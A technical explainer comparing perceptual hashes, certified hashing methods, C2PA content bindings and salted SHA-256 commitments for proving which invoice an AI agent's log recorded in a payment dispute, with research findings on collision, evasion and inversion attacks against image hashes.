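A digest that tolerates more differences has to be longer. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, proved a lower bound, and Holmgren and colleagues gave a tighter one. For *n*-bit inputs and a tolerance of *t* bits, the digest needs more than

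log₂ C(*n*, *t*)

bits, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* positions out of *n*.

The invoice scan has 1,075 × 1,520 pixels, or 1,634,000 bits in pure black and white. A hash that tolerates 100 changed pixels would need at least 1,540 bits, or about 193 bytes. Ignoring constant factors, Holmgren's method would need about 2,300 bits, and the 2021 method about 25,600. Any of these would be small enough for an agent log.

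Greyscale and colour images need far longer digests. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) presents the first property-preserving hash that compares images by the total change in their pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the digest is 258,889 bits (about 32 kilobytes), which is more than a fifth of the uncompressed image's size and about 1,000 times the length of a SHA-256 digest.

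Even at this size, the tolerance allows a total change of only about 15,000 brightness levels across 150,528 colour values, or an average of a tenth of a level per value. The guarantee also rules out only one kind of attack, making two images within the limit fail to match. Asghar and colleagues offer only some evidence that forcing distant images to match would be difficult.

### Near in pixels and far in meaning

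The main problem is that the harmful change to the invoice is much smaller than the harmless ones, and a longer digest wouldn't solve it. The table gives rough figures for the greyscale scan, assuming that the page has 1,000 characters and that moving it sideways changes about 26 pixels in each.

| Change to the scan | Total change in levels | What a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The 1 becomes a 7 | 5,100 | The amount is $6,000 higher |
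| Recompression alters each pixel by one level on average | 1.6 million | Nothing |
| The page moves sideways by one pixel | 6.6 million | Nothing |

With the same tolerance of a tenth of a level per value, Asghar's method would allow a total change of about 163,000 levels. It would guarantee a match between the $1,200 and $7,200 invoices, but not between the original and its recompressed copy. Raising the tolerance until the recompressed copy matched wouldn't help, because the altered invoice would still match. The digest would take about 420 kilobytes, more than many JPEGs of such a page.

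Holmgren and colleagues mention a common way around this problem, which is to turn each image into a list of features and count how many differ. But the proof then covers only the comparison of the lists, so it offers no protection if an attacker can give two different images the same features. Holmgren and colleagues describe NeuralHash as essentially a failed attempt at a robust property-preserving hash for similar images.

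### Networks trained for a certificate

Another approach keeps the neural network and tries to prove how it will behave for each image. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ while limiting how far an attacker could move the digest. A verifier program then computes the range of digests that small changes to a particular image could produce. If the whole range falls within the matching threshold, no change that small can cause a missed match, even one found by a future attack.

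The verifier does this by tracking the range of possible values through the network. In the paper's toy example, the input can be anything from −1 to 2. The first layer doubles it, giving −2 to 4, and then replaces negative values with zero, giving 0 to 4. The next two layers multiply by 3 and by 4, so the output must lie between 0 and 48. Real networks have many more numbers, and the ranges can become too wide to prove anything unless training keeps them narrow.

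The table shows the share of test images that the verifier could certify. The networks in the last two rows were trained against changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 in each pixel value, the same size of change that the middle column covers.

| Training | No missed match (photos) | No false match (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| With simulated attacks | 0.01% | 0% |
| CertPHash | 100% | 95.4% |

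The photos were only 64 by 64 pixels. The certificate against false matches is much weaker evidence. The verifier couldn't handle larger networks, so Yang and colleagues had to use a small one on digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The certificate also covers only collisions between images in the test set, but a forger can make any image.

Yang and colleagues also tried attacks that made larger changes than the certificate covers. On photos, forced missed matches fell from 89% with ordinary training to 1% with certified training. Forced false matches fell from 90% to 19%, only slightly lower than the 22% achieved by training with simulated attacks.

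### What certification costs

Yang and colleagues found no overall loss of accuracy. They measured how well each function separated edited copies from different images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 16 kinds of edit, CertPHash scored 0.98, PhotoDNA 0.93, PDQ 0.92 and NeuralHash 0.84. The CertPHash network in this test was trained to resist changes of only one level, but training for larger changes had little effect on the score.

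Two later studies found serious problems. *RD-PHash*, by Jiang, Sun and colleagues, measured how much information each bit of the digest carried across 1,000 photos. A bit scores 1 if it is set in half of the images and 0 if it never changes. PDQ averaged 1.00, while the paper's version of CertPHash averaged 0.50 or 0.43, depending on how it was trained. At 0.43, a 256-bit digest carries at most 110 bits of information.

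*Double Down on Defense* compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated images. The PhotoDNA version of CertPHash matched 5.9% of the pairs, and the PDQ version matched all of them. The PDQ result may partly reflect the test, which used one threshold for all eight functions. The two studies also share several researchers, who were promoting their own defences. Still, the result shows why a certificate against missed matches means little without a false-match rate, since a function that matches everything would earn a perfect certificate.

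The defence in *Double Down on Defense*, called DualShield, has the same weakness. It adds random noise to both images, compares 5,000 noisy pairs and takes a majority vote. If *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of pairs that match, DualShield certifies every change with an L2 distance below

σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ = 0.1 is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If all 5,000 pairs match, *p* is 0.9986 and the certified distance is 0.2993, which is the most the test can give. Seven of the eight functions averaged exactly that, including the one that matched every unrelated pair.

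A distance of 0.3 is also very small. In a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, an attacker could reach that distance by changing 0.7% of the colour values by one level each. Ordinary recompression can easily change the image by more than that.

DualShield did much better in practice than its certificate suggests. It also makes subtle changes to each original image before publication to make copies harder to push past the threshold. Attackers who knew the function and the defence evaded matching in 11.8% of attempts, compared with 98.6% without the defence. One of the unprotected functions, *DINOHash*, failed every time, although its developers had trained it to resist such attacks. It had no certificate. The researchers didn't test forced false matches.

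DualShield can't protect a log that holds only digests, because it has to add noise to the original image during the comparison. A company that still had the original could show it to the investigator instead.

### Extra steps, secret keys and second hashes

Bhatia and Meng proposed hashing NeuralHash's digest with SHA-256. Equal digests stay equal, but digests that differ by even one bit now look unrelated, so an attacker can't tell from the output whether a forged image is getting closer to its target. They found in tests that this greatly hindered near-collisions and that they could no longer use a picture's digest to guess which of ten categories it belonged to.

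Their evasion attack, which blends in a little of another picture, changed the NeuralHash digest in all 10,000 trials, and they acknowledge that it would work just as well with the extra step. Two images with equal NeuralHash digests would still collide. The extra step doesn't hinder a forger who has the original image and the function, since they can compute the NeuralHash digests directly. It would make things worse for the supplier, because a copy whose NeuralHash digest differed by one bit could no longer count as a near match.

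Secret keys are an older idea. *A Novel Block-DCT and PCA Based Image Perceptual Hashing Algorithm* (2013) describes a method by Fridrich that compares blocks of an image with random patterns generated from a key. Holmgren and colleagues explain how a key can strengthen a non-robust property-preserving hash. The function encrypts each digest, so the guarantee holds even if attackers can request digests and comparisons, as long as they don't have the function's code. A neutral service could offer such a hash without the strict query limits that Madden and colleagues' results depend on. But if the company held the key, it could attack the function itself.

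Jiang and colleagues tested a related idea against an attacker who knew the random numbers. In PDQ, many coefficients lie close to the median, so their bits flip easily. The hash they tested, RD-PHash, mixes the coefficients using a fixed table of random numbers, which moves most of them further from the median. For image changes of the same size, it reduced the number of flipped bits by up to 71%. This result is not backed by a proof, and it covers evasion but not forged matches.

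Combining two hashes helps against only one kind of attack at a time. If both must match, a forger has to defeat both, so one function with a proven guarantee against false matches protects the pair, but an honest copy is rejected if it fails either hash. If either match is enough, an honest copy is less likely to be rejected, but a forger has to defeat only one hash. The two functions may also fail together, since *Double Down on Defense* cites attacks whose changes carry over from one perceptual hash to another.

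### What the guarantees would do for the invoice

A robust property-preserving hash could help if the parties had black-and-white, losslessly saved copies. With a tolerance of 10 pixels, the supplier's copy would match despite a few stray specks. The version of the invoice altered from $1,200 to $7,200 would differ in 20 pixels and wouldn't match, and the insurer couldn't make any other image outside the tolerance match either. None of the attacks on PhotoDNA or NeuralHash would apply.

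Recompression would probably spoil this. Converting the copy to black and white would remove most of the faint changes, but pixels at the edges of letters could still flip. If one pixel flipped in each of 1,000 characters, the genuine copy would differ from the original 50 times as much as the altered invoice does. The hash also wouldn't catch a supplier who bills twice, because shifting the page sideways by one pixel would put the second invoice far outside the tolerance.

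CertPHash could do harm here, because a certificate for the $1,200 invoice could guarantee that the altered $7,200 version matches it. CertPHash's 64-by-64-pixel images are the same size as PDQ's grid, on which the altered digit changed one cell by about 13 levels. If that change is split evenly between two cells, each changes by 6 to 7 levels, within the certified limit of 8.

The dispute is over whether the two amounts are equal, and SHA-256 is already a strong test of equality. The software could hash the amount instead of the image, so changes to the image's compression or margins wouldn't matter. But it would have to read the amount first, and a misread digit may have caused the dispute.

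## What to store: exact hash, perceptual hash or the content itself

The main standard for recording where media come from uses both kinds of hash, but accepts only the cryptographic kind as proof. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded, publishes it as Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard creates a signed record for each file, called a manifest, with statements about how it was made and edited. The rules below come from version 2.3, dated December 2025.

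### Hard and soft bindings

A manifest is useful only if people can tell which file it belongs to. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification requires a standard manifest to contain one hard binding, made up of one or more cryptographic hashes of the file. A manifest may also contain soft bindings, which are either perceptual hashes or invisible watermarks. An invisible watermark hides an identifier in the picture or sound.

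The hard binding shows whether anyone has changed the file. Soft bindings help people find a manifest that has become separated from its file, which often happens when a social media site resizes a picture and discards the attached data. Software can then search an online repository for the manifest, using a watermark or, if there isn't one, a perceptual hash.

C2PA says in its implementation guidance that different content can have the same soft binding, by accident or because someone has attacked the hash function. It therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. It also recommends checking every match, for example by having a person compare the picture with a thumbnail in the manifest. A forger might make a fake that leads to a genuine photograph's manifest, but the fake's SHA-256 digest wouldn't match the one in that manifest.

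In one of C2PA's examples, a video of civil unrest reappears years later with a new, false manifest. A news producer computes a soft binding, finds the original manifest in a repository, confirms by eye that it belongs to the same video, and notices that its timestamp is earlier. The perceptual hash only has to find the old record, which the producer can then judge by its thumbnail, signature and date. The same search in an agent log that holds only digests would find an entry with no content to inspect.

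Even a hard binding protects only the bytes it covers. A manifest often sits inside the file it describes, so the hash has to skip that part. C2PA used to list the parts to hash, but dropped that method after learning of attacks that added content outside those parts without changing the hash. It now lists the parts to skip, so the hash covers anything new by default. Stone's format for agent logs has a more basic version of this problem because its row digests leave out the agent's inputs.

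### Microsoft's case against fingerprints

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* calls fingerprinting "not a viable path to high-confidence validation". High confidence means that a tool can verify claims about a file's origin and edits with certainty, under defined conditions. The paper considers a hypothetical system that combines signed manifests, watermarks and perceptual hashes, and lists 60 possible combinations of check results. Only 20 give high confidence, and in each of them an attached manifest or a watermark leads to a cryptographic hash that matches the file.

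In another combination, which closely resembles the invoice dispute, the perceptual hash matches a record but the cryptographic hash in that record doesn't match the file. Microsoft classifies such a file as modified and gives the result low confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its perceptual hash.

Microsoft's report may be too cautious when a perceptual hash leads to a record whose cryptographic hash matches the file. It still calls this only a "possible match", but an exact match is equally strong however someone found the record. This adds little to the case for perceptual hashes, because anyone with the exact file could have searched for its SHA-256 digest instead.

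Microsoft's other reasons include collisions, deliberate attacks, the cost of running a large database and the difficulty of replacing a weak hash function. Human reviewers would catch some errors, but they need an image to look at, and even a thumbnail takes far more space than a digest. The report suggests computing longer hashes from finer image blocks to make attacks harder. A finer grid might also detect the changed digit on the invoice, but it would be even more sensitive to a shifted margin.

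The report still recommends perceptual hashes for high-stakes manual investigations. They are good for recognising files after routine changes, such as format conversion, and can help trace leaks. Investigators can also use them to check for edits between versions of a file. All these uses assume that a person will examine the result.

Microsoft has a reason to favour signed manifests because it is a founder of C2PA, but the verdict also counts against PhotoDNA, which it owns. The argument about small edits applies fully to a dispute in which an investigator compares one file with one log entry, but the argument about database costs doesn't.

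### Guessing the input from its digest

Storing only a digest does not always keep the input private. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but if an input has few possible values, a person can hash each of them and see which digest matches. US Social Security numbers have nine digits, and a good graphics card can hash all billion nine-digit numbers in less than a second. If a tool's response to an agent is always either "approved" or "rejected", hashing those two words is enough to tell which one the agent received.

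An invoice is harder to guess, but guessing it is sometimes still feasible. Suppose a competitor sees the company's log and knows everything in a 50-kilobyte PDF invoice except the amount. There are a million possible amounts below $10,000, counting cents. A computer that hashes a gigabyte a second could try them all in about a minute. If the PDF also contains its creation time to the second, and the competitor knows only the day, the search would take about 50 days. A scanned invoice is much safer because nobody could reproduce the visual noise, which differs slightly in every scan.

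The usual defence is a salt, a string of random bytes that the software adds to the input before hashing. If the salt sits in the log beside the digest, a guesser can simply add it to every attempt, so it only prevents them from reusing the same work on other entries. A secret salt stops the guessing. If *r* is 32 secret random bytes and *x* is the invoice file, the log can hold

*c* = *H*(*r* ∥ *x*),

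where ∥ means that the software joins the two strings. Even someone who guessed the file correctly couldn't confirm the guess without *r*, which has 2^256 possible values.

Cryptographers call *c* a commitment. If the company later reveals *r* and *x*, anyone can recompute *c*. To pass off a different invoice as the one it logged, the company would have to find a SHA-256 collision. The salt needs a fixed length. Otherwise, someone could move the boundary between salt and file and present the same bytes as a different pair.

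C2PA lets software add a random salt of 16 or 32 bytes to parts of a manifest. This is useful when a publisher removes a statement such as a photographer's name, because the manifest still contains the statement's digest. The name would be easy to guess from that digest unless the publisher had used a salt and removed it along with the name.

A company could instead use one secret key for the whole log, with a keyed hash function such as HMAC. Identical files would still have identical digests, so the company could spot an invoice that arrives twice. But if it gave the supplier the key to check one entry, the supplier could test guesses about the contents of all the others. The company can avoid this by deriving a separate salt for each entry from the key and revealing only the salt for the disputed entry, although the digests would then no longer show duplicates.

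Secret salts give a company a new way to cheat. If it doesn't want anyone to check an entry, it can claim to have lost the salt. To prevent this, the company could send the supplier *r* and *c* on the day it receives the invoice. The supplier already knows what the invoice contains, so it learns nothing new about the contents. If someone later has a right to have the entry erased, deleting every copy of *r* makes it impossible to guess the contents from *c*, which stays in the log.

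### What perceptual digests reveal

Salting would make a perceptual hash useless for matching, because similar pictures would no longer have similar digests. An operator can encrypt the digests in storage, but has to decrypt them for an ordinary comparison.

Unprotected perceptual hashes can reveal something about the pictures they were computed from. Some tools for combating image-based sexual abuse let people who fear that someone will share an intimate picture of them submit only its hash. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) found that low-budget attacks using generative AI could partly reverse such hashes. They recommended matching methods that keep the hashes secret.

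In the same year, Madden and colleagues also studied inversion but concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were robust against it. Deryck and colleagues have since recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA digests, which supports the privacy concern, at least for that function. Even a rough outline may reveal too much about a victim of abuse. Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as recovering a picture, because a generative model can produce a convincing face from a few blurred shapes but will invent much of the detail.

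An invoice would probably leak less through inversion. PDQ's grid is too coarse for anyone to read the amount from a digest. Hashing every possible amount and comparing digests wouldn't work well either, since many amounts would produce the same or nearly the same digest.

A supplier's invoices share a template, so someone with one invoice and a copy of the log could look for entries with similar perceptual hashes. The matches could show which suppliers the company uses and how often they bill it. If the documents were letters from a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer, the letterhead alone would be sensitive.

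An unsalted SHA-256 digest reveals nothing about the template, but someone who already knows the rest of the file can use it to confirm the amount. A perceptual digest hides the amount but can reveal the template. If the log holds both, a guesser may be able to use the perceptual digest to choose which template to try, then confirm the details with the SHA-256 digest.

C2PA also warns that soft bindings can expose personal details a photographer has removed from a picture's manifest before publishing it. If an earlier manifest in a repository still contains those details, anyone with the public picture could compute its soft binding and find that manifest. C2PA therefore recommends making soft bindings optional and telling creators about the trade-off.

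### Four ways to record the invoice

The table compares four records of the disputed invoice, assuming the supplier received a copy of the logged digests on the day of the payment, so neither side can change them without the other noticing. The storage figures are for 1,000 attachments a day over 180 days, each at Microsoft's 5 MB limit.

| What the company stores | What it can prove | What a deceiver could dispute | What it leaks | Storage |
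|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest | That a surviving file is the one logged | Whether a mismatch means fraud or harmless resaving | Guessable contents, unless salted | 5.8 MB |
| PDQ digest | That a similar-looking page was logged, if nobody tampered with the copy | The amount, and whether a match or mismatch is genuine | Template and rough layout | 5.8 MB |
| Both digests | The same as the SHA-256 digest if the exact file survives, otherwise the same as PDQ | The amount, if only altered copies survive | Both of the above | 11.5 MB |
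| Encrypted original and SHA-256 digest | The contents of the logged file, including the amount | Whether that file came from the supplier, and why a key is missing | Everything, if the key leaks | Up to 900 GB |

If only a SHA-256 digest is stored, proving what the system saw depends on someone having kept the exact file. A careful supplier would therefore archive the file it sent rather than rely on exporting it again later.

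A PDQ digest alone wouldn't settle the dispute, because both invoices would probably match it. Even if the supplier's file were genuine, a dishonest company could cite the published attacks and suggest that the supplier had forged the match, and the digest couldn't disprove this.

Storing a perceptual digest alongside the SHA-256 digest helps only a little. When the SHA-256 digest matches, the perceptual one adds nothing. When it doesn't, a perceptual match suggests that the file came from the same template, but neither side disputes that. A clear perceptual mismatch is somewhat more useful, because it can suggest that someone produced the wrong document by mistake. This may justify storing another 32 bytes, but only if the company protects the perceptual digests as carefully as other confidential data.

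If the company stores the original, an investigator can read the amount. The supplier's resaved copy doesn't need a matching hash, because people can compare it with the original by eye. The investigator can also repeat the resizing to see what the model received, if the log identifies the software and its settings. If a hash function became unsafe, the company could compute new digests from the original.

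For invoices, storing the originals is cheap. Cloud storage typically costs two or three cents per gigabyte a month, so even the maximum of 900 GB would cost roughly $20 a month. Agents that operate a computer screen produce much more data. One that saves a half-megabyte screenshot every five seconds would produce about 2.9 GB in an eight-hour day. For 1,000 such agents, 180 days of screenshots would take up about 520 TB and cost $10,000 to $15,000 a month to store. A company could avoid most of that cost by keeping only the screenshots its agents relied on for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

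The larger drawback of storing the content is having to protect and manage it. A thief who steals the encrypted files and the key can read every invoice, and the company has to manage access, retention and requests for erasure. This is the main argument for keeping only digests, and it is stronger for medical records or private messages than for invoices. A company can reduce the risk by encrypting each file with a separate key and deleting that key when the dispute period ends.

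The company also shouldn't be the only one able to open the file, or it could claim to have lost the key. It could give the supplier a copy of the key for that invoice and store the encrypted file with a third party. The supplier has already seen the invoice, so the key gives it no new information, and the third party can't read the file.

The log needs a digest of the original as well as the encrypted file. Dodis, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Woodage showed in 2018 that with AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, a dishonest sender can prepare one encrypted file that opens as two different files with two different keys. A company could use such a file to produce either a $1,200 invoice or a $7,200 one by choosing which key to reveal. Only one of the two invoices would match the logged digest of the original, which would expose the substitution.

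For payments, the encrypted original with a salted digest is the best of the four records. A salted SHA-256 digest alone is reasonable when the content is too sensitive to keep and the other party will probably keep its file unchanged. A perceptual digest alone is hard to justify for any dispute in which small details matter.

### A valid signature on a false invoice

None of these records shows who made the invoice. The company could log a doctored $1,200 file on the first day, encrypt it and hash it correctly. To catch this, the supplier would have to notice that the digest it received didn't match the file it sent, and object at once.

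A signature from the supplier would help more. If the supplier signed every invoice, the company couldn't change one digit to make a convincing $1,200 version, because that would invalidate the signature. The supplier could still sign two versions, but the logged digest would then show which one arrived.

However, a valid signature doesn't make the amount correct. *Media Integrity and Authentication* says that verified provenance doesn't prove content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. C2PA likewise designed its specification to check whether statements belong to a file and haven't been tampered with, without judging them good or bad. The specification also separates what a signature protects from what the signer vouches for. If a photo's ordinary metadata includes a location, the hash may cover it, but the signer isn't responsible for the location's accuracy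 unless it repeats the location in its own signed statement.

Better hardware doesn't remove this limit. Apple has published the design of Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the pixel data at the sensor, before any other software can change it. But InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objection that someone can photograph a screen. The company could display a doctored invoice on a monitor and photograph it, and the signature would be genuine.

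*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper based on a technical study of C2PA, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Legal evidence would include records used in an invoice dispute that reaches court. The signature methods recommended in C2PA's guidance all use elliptic curves or RSA, which are affected by the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December. The SHA-256 hard bindings don't depend on either.

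Even a perfect signature would prove only that the supplier had billed $7,200. The supplier would need the contract or purchase order to show that the company owed that amount.
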